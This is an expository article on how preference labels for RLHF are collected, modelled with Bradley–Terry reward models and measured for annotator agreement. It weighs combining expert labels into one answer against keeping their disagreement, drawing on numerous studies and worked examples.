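# Expert disagreement and deliberation in preference data for AI alignment

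## How preference labels are collected and used in training

Preference data are made up of preference labels. A preference label records a judgement, by a person or another model, that one of a language model's responses is better than another, or it gives a score to a single response. Developers use these labels late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and answer questions, to shape qualities that nobody can write down as an exact rule, such as tact, clarity and caution. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, including trained experts, often disagree about which label to give, and researchers are divided over what developers should keep when that happens.

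Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "I haven't slept in three days and I don't see the point of any of this." The model drafts two replies. In reply A, it mentions that it is an AI and not a professional, gives the number of a crisis line and urges the user to call. In reply B, it acknowledges the exhaustion, asks what the last three days have been like and suggests talking to a doctor. Three psychiatrists compare the replies. One picks A as less likely to end in harm. Another picks B because she thinks a user who gets little more than a phone number will leave and not come back. The third also picks A, but only for the line about not being a professional. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed three real psychiatrists with roughly these outlooks, who had scored single replies on five-point scales rather than choosing between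 pairs.

A typical training file would keep the user's message, both replies and the fact that A won. It would omit the vote for B and the different reasons for the two votes for A.

### From two replies to a trained model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test, to write sample answers to prompts (the texts to which a model responds). The team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language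 model so that its outputs earned higher scores from the reward model. This step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so it could not teach the language model any contractor preferences that the reward model had failed to learn from the rankings.

Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

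To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a prompt and response together. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Because the probability depends only on that difference, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, as Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only relative to another reward.

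Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies, A and B, and 60 choose A. The reward gap that reproduces this split satisfies σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The psychiatrists' vote of two to one gives a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. No finite gap reproduces a unanimous vote, because σ approaches 1 only as the gap grows without limit.

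For each comparison, training minimises the loss −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the dataset keeps all 100 judgements, 60 for A and 40 for B, the average loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 1.5 (about 0.41), where it is about 0.67. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average loss to 1.25, because each of the 40 votes for B then adds a large loss. If the dataset stores only the majority result, "A beat B", the loss is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. Other examples in the data will limit the gap, and so will short training (Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice), but the information that 40 people disagreed is lost.

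Keeping every vote still loses some information. A gap of 0.41 is equally consistent with a population in which each person leans slightly towards A and would choose it six times in ten, and one in which 60 per cent firmly want A and 40 per cent firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a single underlying strength and treats the observed choices as noisy reflections of it. This describes the first population far better than the second, which the three psychiatrists seem to resemble more closely.

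Once the reward model is trained, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is a proxy for what people want, so optimising for it too strongly degrades the model, and developers limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. According to Lambert, the open models Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 all use DPO. DPO learns from the same kind of file as a reward model does, so it also lacks any information lost when the file was made.

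Developers no longer rely on preference data alone in this late stage of training. In mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer, they now also reward models for getting it right. They therefore use preference labels mainly for questions without a checkable answer, where competent judges have the most room to disagree.

### Where the labels come from

Developers collect preference labels from crowd workers, AI models and the users of their products. Records from these sources look similar but omit different information.

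Developers usually hire crowd workers through a data vendor. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks and an instruction document full of priorities and corner cases. The worker sees a conversation and two responses and marks a scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale, which has no option for a tie, and let workers add notes on the conversation. The developers reduced all of this to a binary signal for the reward model, so the strength of a preference may be collected but not used in training. Experts such as the psychiatrists work in much the same format but cost more.

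Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe in *Position* that the major public preference datasets rely on a single annotator per example or publish one merged label. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with separate judgements from each annotator, which found disagreement in more than 30 per cent of examples. HelpSteer2 was first released with only the mean of its annotators' scores, and the individual annotations followed in a later release. Xu and colleagues also cite a study which found that developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022.

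AI-generated labels come from a language model instead of a human annotator. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the method that popularised the practice, a judging model receives a prompt, two responses and a written principle, and chooses the response that better fits the principle. Developers once took the choice from the probabilities the judge assigned to the letters A and B, but now the judge more often writes out its reasoning before choosing. Developers can also have a model score several responses separately, then pair the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

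Much of the appeal of AI-generated labels is their low price. Lambert puts one human preference label at around a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and one AI-generated label at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated labels have low noise and high bias. Low noise in AI-generated labels is not evidence of agreement among judges, because a thousand labels from one model all reflect that model's tendencies, including a documented preference for its own responses. If the model assigns 60 per cent to response A and 40 per cent to response B, those figures express its uncertainty about a single choice and need not match how any group of people would divide. An AI-generated label may come with a written explanation, which most human records lack, but the explanation does not record any person's reasoning.

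Users mostly vote on one response at a time, with a thumb up or down. Each record contains the conversation, the response and the vote. The Bradley–Terry formula needs two responses to compare, so developers must use a method designed for single rated responses, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO). The records also leave out users who read the response but didn't vote, and who may well have felt differently from those who did. The distressed user in the example might give a thumbs up to a reply that all three psychiatrists would have rejected. Some products show two responses side by side and ask the user to choose, which yields an ordinary pair.

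All three sources are in use in 2025–2026, as far as public documents show. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, chats that users reported through thumbs and feedback buttons, and synthetic data from language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model adds that workers from data platforms carry out "preference selection". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* names users, human trainers and synthetic data as sources of its training data in general, but doesn't name sources of preference labels in particular. According to Lambert, NVIDIA mixes purchased human preferences with feedback from language models. Lambert also writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that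 companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage, which gives them little reason to publish it.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

Raw percentage agreement makes annotators look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two annotators each pick the first response 90 per cent of the time without reading anything, they will still agree on 82 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible improvement over chance. The two careless annotators would score 0, while perfect agreement scores 1.

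Correcting for chance can greatly reduce agreement figures. Ouyang and colleagues reported raw agreement of 72–77 per cent among their contractors, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how AI papers report reliability, notes that they did not correct for chance. If each response in a pair were equally likely to be chosen, chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement, and 75 per cent raw agreement would be a kappa of 0.5. For comparison, the review lists a grading study in which two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.835 with each other. Against the human grades, a single AI judge reached 0.567 and a crude text-matching rule reached 0.049, which is chance level.

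Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement, for any number of raters and for scores as well as choices. *PsyAgent* (2026) gives the definition α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed within items and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters match exactly, 0 when they agree only at chance level, and negative when scores for the same item differ more than scores picked at random.

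The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or inconsistency. It can be calculated for a single rater or for the mean of several, and is usually higher for the mean. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) had four raters judge chatbot behaviour and reported an ICC on its main measure of 0.82 for one rater and 0.95 for the mean of four. Jafari and colleagues follow convention in treating an ICC below 0.40 as poor, an ICC of 0.75 or more as excellent, and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions.

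A low coefficient can have causes that matter very little for training. Here two raters score four replies from 1 to 5:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both raters put the first three replies level and the fourth last, but Rater Y scores every reply two points lower. For alpha on an interval scale, disagreement is the squared difference between scores. The two scores for each reply differ by 2, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 4. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the average squared difference across all pairs of the eight scores, which is 19/7, or about 2.71. Alpha is then 1 − 4 / 2.71, or about −0.47, which is worse than chance even though the raters rank the replies identically. Alpha is this low because it measures absolute agreement, meaning whether the scores match, and ignores the order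 in which each rater places the replies. On the same scores, the absolute-agreement ICC for the raters' mean is 0.2, and a version of the ICC that disregards constant offsets is 1.

Whether the offset does harm depends on how the developer turns scores into pairs. If each pair comes from a single rater's scores, X and Y yield the same labels (replies 1, 2 and 3 each beat reply 4), and the two-point difference does not affect the reward model's training data. If the developer pools scores across raters, the offset can produce a label that neither rater agrees with. For example, if only Y scores reply 1 and only X scores reply 4, reply 4 wins by 3 to 2, even though both raters prefer reply 1.

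*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* reports an offset of this kind. One rater averaged 2.47 on the main scale, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the others, compared with 0.91–0.95 among the other three. Taking the median of the four raters' scores removed the effect. In the same data, alpha was negative for four models whose behaviour hardly changed from day to day, even though the raters agreed most on these models. The scores varied so little that a few stray ones were enough to make alpha negative.

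*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates a rater's systematic bias, which calibration can correct, from poor agreement on rank, which it counts as true unreliability. *PsyEvo* (2026), an evaluation of a counselling chatbot with three raters and 25 cases, reports alphas between 0.035 and 0.350 on its six dimensions, but cautions that such figures do not show whether the raters rank the competing systems in the same order. Checking this requires each rater's individual scores, so the dataset must retain them. Not every constant offset is an error that calibration should remove. If a psychiatrist marks down every reply that does not disclose that it comes from an AI, she is applying a principle, and raising her scores to the average would remove that judgment from the data.

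### Four views of what to collect

Two of the three psychiatrists voted for A and one for B, and there are four broad views on what the developer should store. Some would store a single combined label, "A", because the chatbot can send only one reply and a fixed rule such as majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Others would store all three votes, because a split among competent judges is itself a fact about the question that the model should learn. A third group would have the psychiatrists debate the case and then store the judgement all three accept, if they reach one. A fourth would store each psychiatrist's reasons for her choice, so that the model can learn the considerations and apply them to conversations no psychiatrist has read.

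## The case for combining labels into one answer

Supporters of storing only "A beat B" from the three psychiatrists' votes have a serious argument. They hold that most comparisons have a better answer, that individual annotators' mistakes cancel out, and that training needs a single target whatever the annotators think.

### Most pairs, many annotators, one target

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They used language models to rate how controversial the comparisons were in a portion of under a million pairs. The models rated 73.8 per cent of these pairs as low in controversiality, 20.0 per cent as medium and 6.2 per cent as high. Human annotators checked a random sample of 500 items and accepted the models' rating in 90.6 per cent of cases. The percentages are therefore predictions of where people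 would disagree, not counts of people's votes.

The estimate also reflects what public datasets contain. About 73 per cent of the prompts ask for information or for help with code, and only 11 per cent ask for advice. The share of easy pairs would probably be lower in a dataset of messages like the sleepless user's. Still, the estimate is roughly in line with what Zhang and colleagues found in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples.

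The claim that errors cancel rests on arithmetic. Suppose one reply in each pair really is better, and each annotator picks it 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three annotators is then right 78 per cent of the time, among five 84 per cent and among eleven 92 per cent. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why a developer might prefer five quick judgements to one slow one.

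The theorem assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one pair in five has a feature that misleads most people, such as a confident tone that hides a factual error. Annotators might be right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary pairs and 30 per cent of the time on misleading ones. Each annotator is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the accuracy of the majority vote levels off at about 80 per cent as more annotators are added, because most of a large group will get nearly every misleading pair wrong.

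The third claim is that someone or something has to settle the dispute before the user sees an answer. Even soft labels, which keep the share of votes on each side, only change the size of the reward gap. In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. One plausible explanation is that when annotators reward and punish the same content equally often, the content doesn't predict which response wins, so the model relies on whatever else correlates with winning. Liu and colleagues call these experiments under-studied and ask whether a single reward model can capture such varied preferences at all.

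One project's main results favour cleaning up labels before training on them. The team trained reward models on 26 million pairs that had passed its checks. The best of these models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, most of which test whether a reward model scores the better response higher. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting dataset brought no improvement.

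The team then returned to the 14 million pairs it had discarded, swapped the winner and loser in those that contradicted its human-guided checks, and retrained the model. The average rose to 88.6. If the discarded labels had mostly recorded one legitimate side of a dispute, reversing them should have done about as much harm as good. The improvement suggests that many were mistakes.

However, the procedure had already removed much of the disagreement that would test the argument. Annotators prioritized objective pairs with low controversiality, and the team dropped any pair that an annotator couldn't decide. The benchmarks also score each answer against one correct label, and Liu and colleagues noticed that the benchmarks' test pairs tend to have a clear winner. The results show that combining labels works when a better answer exists, but they provide much less evidence about the remaining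 quarter of pairs.

### Training only on pairs where judges agree

A developer who wants one answer could go further and discard every pair on which judges split. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, tested this on pairs of almost equally good responses. To build their dataset, Donkey, they had a small language model write about 10,000 open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories, and had GPT-4o answer each one twice.

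The judges in this study are two models, the reward model ArmoRM and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Liu and colleagues trained. No people voted on the pairs. Yin and Shi use "consensus" for pairs on which both models score the same response higher, with no discussion between them. The two agreed on about 63 per cent of pairs, which is a kappa of only about 0.27 if each judge picks the first and second response equally often. On older datasets, where one response is often plainly worse, Yin and Shi found that reward models agree 80–90 per cent of the time.

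They then trained a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, on different selections of labels and scored each resulting model by averaging its win rates against fixed reference answers on two chat benchmarks.

| Labels used for training | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0 | 42.60 |
| Random labels | 10,000 | 46.36 |
| ArmoRM alone | 6,000 | 51.95 |
| Skywork alone | 6,000 | 52.13 |
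| Only pairs where both agree | 6,000 | 55.86 |
| ArmoRM alone | 10,000 | 54.65 |
| Skywork alone | 10,000 | 56.40 |
| Agreed labels, random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 54.62 |

With 6,000 pairs, shared labels beat either judge's own labels by almost four points. This is what Yin and Shi mean when they call consensus preferences more data-efficient. The advantage is per pair, since Skywork's labels on all 10,000 pairs did slightly better than the shared labels.

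The disputed pairs contributed little. Replacing ArmoRM's labels on them with random ones made almost no difference (54.65 against 54.62), and replacing Skywork's lowered the score by 1.8 points. Yin and Shi conclude that individual preferences contain real but weak information. They also warn against treating the split as one between correct and incorrect labels.

Requiring more judges to agree reduced the score. On one of the two benchmarks, the model scored 52.21 with two judges, 50.79 with three and 46.70 with four, while the number of surviving pairs fell from 6,300 to 4,000 and then 3,000. Yin and Shi blame the shortage of data, and another of their results supports this explanation. With 6,000 pairs labelled by Skywork alone, the model scored 47.15 on the same benchmark, barely more than with the 3,000 pairs on which four judges agreed.

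The grader was also a model, by default Qwen2-72B. In Yin and Shi's measurements, it matches human judgements 67.9 per cent of the time, slightly above the 65.7 per cent reported for a single human annotator. Labels that two models favour may also score well with a third because all three have learned similar preferences. Donkey is good evidence that agreement between models makes training more efficient, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a disagreement among three psychiatrists is noise.

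### Replacing crowds with experts

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A larger crowd cannot cancel this kind of error, because its members share it. Wu and Aji proposed rating separate qualities, such as accuracy, instead of asking for one overall verdict. This markedly improved the language models' evaluations but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'.

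The study dates from 2023, and annotators now have much better tools. Liu and colleagues measured how much these tools help by having the same annotators work under three conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding model-written notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The gain was 3.2 points.

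The same people took part in each condition, so a developer can apparently get part of what an expert provides by giving ordinary annotators more help. This works best when the answer can be looked up. Annotators can use a search engine to check whether a drug interacts with alcohol, but not to decide whether a desperate user should first be given a phone number or asked a question.

Using experts does not remove disagreement either. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two experts who classified tutors' actions in transcripts of tutoring sessions. The experts had written the instructions, yet on an early set of 825 utterances they initially chose different labels for 336, or 41 per cent. The scheme had about 30 categories, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between two replies. But a developer who pays for experts will still need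 a way to combine their labels.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Reliability weighting estimates how far to trust each person and adjusts the influence of their labels accordingly. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this by adding one number per expert, α, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

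P(expert k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k × (r_A − r_B))

Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. An expert with an α of 1 should then choose A 73 per cent of the time, and one with an α of 2 should choose it 88 per cent of the time. An α of 0 gives 50 per cent, so the expert's choices provide no information about the rewards and do not affect them. An expert with an α of −1 should choose A only 27 per cent of the time. Training treats this expert's vote for B exactly as it would treat a vote for A from an expert with an α of 1.

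The algorithm learns the rewards and each expert's α together. An expert whose choices consistently match the current rewards gains influence, one whose choices look random loses it, and one whose choices consistently contradict the rewards ends up with a negative α. The experts don't have to judge the same pairs, which matters because many preference datasets have one annotator per example.

Older methods instead measure an annotator's reliability as the probability q that they report the label the model predicts rather than the opposite one. Under these methods, an annotator with a q of 0.9 gets about one in ten pairs wrong however obvious the pairs are, whereas an annotator with a positive α makes fewer mistakes as the gap widens.

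If every reward and every α changes sign, the predicted choices stay the same because the two minus signs cancel. The data therefore cannot be used to tell whether most experts are reliable or most are perverse and the rewards are reversed. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Their method starts with all rewards at zero and all experts weighted equally, so the larger group determines the direction of the rewards. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time. It also outperformed three alternatives on four simulated control tasks.

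Each of those tasks has a true reward to check the answer against, but the reply to the sleepless user does not, so "reliable" ends up meaning "in agreement with most of the others". If two psychiatrists consistently favour replies with disclaimers and the third consistently avoids them, the method could learn a negative α for her and count her votes for B as votes for A. If she agrees with her colleagues on most pairs and dissents only about disclaimers, she keeps a positive α but is outvoted on the pairs where they disagree. In both cases, the formula treats a principled minority the same way as a careless or malicious one.

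Hosseini and colleagues tested no language models, but they list several methods that estimate reliability in language-model training. One of them, RE-PO, jointly estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, and it gives doubtful labels less weight. The same worry applies wherever agreement with other annotators is the only evidence of reliability.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

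A developer can avoid some of this circularity by comparing annotators with themselves. If someone gives the same reply a 10 on Monday and a 100 on Thursday, at least one of those scores is a poor guide to what they want. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) generalize this point, arguing that measurement validity (whether a label measures a preference at all) comes before aggregation. Training on human feedback assumes that annotators have preferences about the responses, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining the labels recovers something meaningful. The dispute over combining labels concerns only the last assumption, and if either of the others fails, there may be nothing worth combining.

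They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they sort labels into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference to report. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. It carries some information, but a better-designed question would produce a more stable answer.
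- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it, and the developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference stays fairly stable across occasions and wordings, and only here does it make sense to ask whether to combine the labels or keep the disagreement.

To see how often people contradict themselves, the team searched PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot conversations, for near-identical items that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of these, 44 involved the same prompt and the same response from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and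 100 on three occasions. Because the classification covers only these 44 contradictions, it doesn't show that most preference labels reflect non-attitudes.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. A large enough average would cancel out random slips of this kind, but not a difference in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a difference, with the more inconsistent half of the annotators rating prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

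The PluriHarms paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of its 150 prompts. Its appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 17 prompts are about 11 per cent of the total, and only the two counts together come to nearly 19 per cent, so the published figure may include flips that came from keeping the inconsistent annotators.

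The measure of inconsistency is also somewhat questionable. For this analysis, the team compared the variance of an annotator's ratings on one theme, such as privacy, with that of random sets of the same person's ratings, rather than comparing repeated answers to the same prompt. An annotator who rates every privacy prompt as very harmful will therefore look consistent, while one who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones may look inconsistent because their ratings are widely spread. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, and a developer who filtered on this measure might remove some of the more discerning annotators.

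Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that annotators' background and personality barely predict inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring and has to detect it from the labels. The simplest check is to repeat some items. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 annotation job costs another $250.

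However, having annotators label the same items again doesn't reveal whether they interpret the question differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass every consistency check while answering different questions. This could be true of the psychiatrists, since each of the three might repeat their votes next month.

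The validity argument challenges every view of what to collect. A developer who keeps the full spread of scores for "Hi there!" is keeping noise. Once annotators have shown that their preferences are stable, the argument does not favor a single combined label.

### Replacing annotators with AI models

AI labeling is the most extreme form of the single-answer approach, because one model can label every pair at very low cost. Liu and colleagues estimate that their human labels cost between $0.10 and $0.70 each. Their example budget assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from a language model that has seen human examples, and $0.01 for large-scale automatic checking. At those prices, $50,000 would buy 100,000 human labels. They estimate that splitting the same amount evenly between human labels and the cheaper kinds would produce a dataset of more than a million pairs.

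The same project shows why the human half of that budget matters. In a single round of labelling, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by human annotators improved it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved the results of their filtering by 0.9 points. These language models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance.

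Liu and colleagues also asked how well different procedures reproduce their verified human labels:

| Who labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models fell furthest behind people on subjective pairs, the ones most likely to divide experts. The top score in the last row comes partly from imitation, because the examples came from the same set of human labels used as the standard.

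#### Testing whether a model can stand in for a person

A developer who wants to replace human annotators with a model needs a standard for deciding when the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human annotators and a modest set of items they have labelled. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator does.

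Suppose the three psychiatrists each judge the same 100 pairs. We leave one out and check, for each pair, whether she or the model agrees better with her two colleagues. The model does better on 15 pairs, she does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as she does on 80 per cent of pairs, and she does at least as well as the model on 85 per cent.

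The test then subtracts an allowance, ε, from the annotator's figure because human labels cost more. For experts, Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2, which lowers the figure from 85 to 65 per cent. The model's 80 per cent must exceed that by more than chance would explain, and with 100 pairs it does. For crowd workers they suggest 0.1, which raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and the margin is then too small to rule out chance. The developer repeats this for each annotator, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets and found that some could replace people on some tasks.

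This improves on quoting one agreement figure because it compares the model with the people it would replace. But the larger allowance for experts makes the test most lenient where human judgement is most expensive. The test also defines a good annotator as one who agrees with the others. The psychiatrist who voted for B would be the easiest of the three to beat, and a model that always reproduced the majority view could pass while removing her view from the data. That may be acceptable to someone who wants one combined label, but the test would be a poor way to decide whether a model can represent a range of experts.

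#### Simulated experts

Some developers might hope to recover that range by asking one model to play several experts. He and colleagues tested this with the tutoring transcripts. They built a persona for each of their two experts from that expert's doctoral thesis. Each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then classified the 825 utterances three times, once as each expert and once with no persona.

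Changing the model affected the labels more than changing the persona did. Labels from the same model under different personas agreed at a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, while labels from different models under the same persona agreed at only about 0.48 to 0.64. The models were classifying what a tutor was doing, in one project with two experts, so preference labels might behave differently. He et al. also caution that they have not shown that the model itself causes a particular pattern of labels.

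The simulated experts also disagreed much less than the real ones. GPT-4o's two personas gave different labels on 110 of the 825 utterances, whereas the two human experts had disagreed on 336. The personas matched the experts' eventual joint decisions only 40.2 and 41.3 per cent of the time. A developer who looked only at the simulated labels would wrongly conclude that the task was fairly uncontroversial. Using models from several companies, as He and colleagues did in their main study, gives more variety, but the models' differences won't necessarily match those between experts.

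#### Questions without a consensus

A judge could also respond to a divided question by declining to favour either side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this, using questions on which people have no consensus, each with two possible stances. The models could give a nuanced account of a question in open-ended answers, but they tended to take a side when they judged between answers or took part in a debate.

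That difference matters for training because the labels come from the model acting as a judge. A model may describe a controversy fairly to a user but favour one side thousands of times when it labels preferences. The reward model would then be trained on nearly unanimous labels for a question that people disagree about.

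## The case for keeping disagreement in the data

A split vote can carry information about the question, the responses or the judges. Annotators may disagree because the user's message has two sensible readings, because one reply is much longer than the other, or because one judge cares most about safety and another about rapport. A developer who stores only the winner can't later tell these cases apart or distinguish them from carelessness.

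Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should preserve variation in labels as an end in itself because it reflects the plurality of human values. In their account, researchers first treated this variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve models. Experiments can't settle whether variation is worth preserving for its own sake, but they can show whether disagreement holds usable information.

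### Why annotators split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of replies and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or ties, they found diverging preferences in 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2. They read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

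| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Two valid readings of the task | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One reply complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
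| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

Annotators disagree for several reasons. One user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both are reasonable readings, and asking the user which one they meant would have settled the matter. Another user's request was clear: whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The replies ran to 356 and 53 words, and annotators differed over how much they wanted to read. When one reply lists acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically and the other rejects the idea, the disagreement is about refusal policy. When a reply contains an error, some annotators may have missed it.

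These causes of disagreement call for different treatment. A developer might train the model to ask about unclear prompts, let users set the length, write a rule for refusals and correct the errors. Training on the majority label instead teaches the model to produce more replies like the winner in all four cases.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than mistakes, explain most disagreements. The exact shares are less certain, because the researchers inferred each cause from the text without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement was just under 0.6 (kappa). The conclusion is also compatible with the gains that Liu and colleagues got from reversing discarded labels, because Liu's group concentrated on objective pairs, where a minority vote is more likely to be wrong. Both datasets consist of ordinary chat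 requests. Experts may disagree for other reasons, such as differing clinical principles.

### Firm camps, unsure judges and hidden ties

Besides firm camps and unsure judges, a 60 to 40 split can come from people who have no preference at all:

| Population | Two people disagree with each other | One person disagrees with their own earlier vote | Would choose "no preference" if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
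| Firm camps: 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsure judges: everyone chooses A six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Hidden ties: 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference and pick at random | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The first column is the same in every row, and it is the only one that a dataset of anonymous, forced choices can fill in. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of such votes can distinguish these populations, so the developer has to collect another kind of data.

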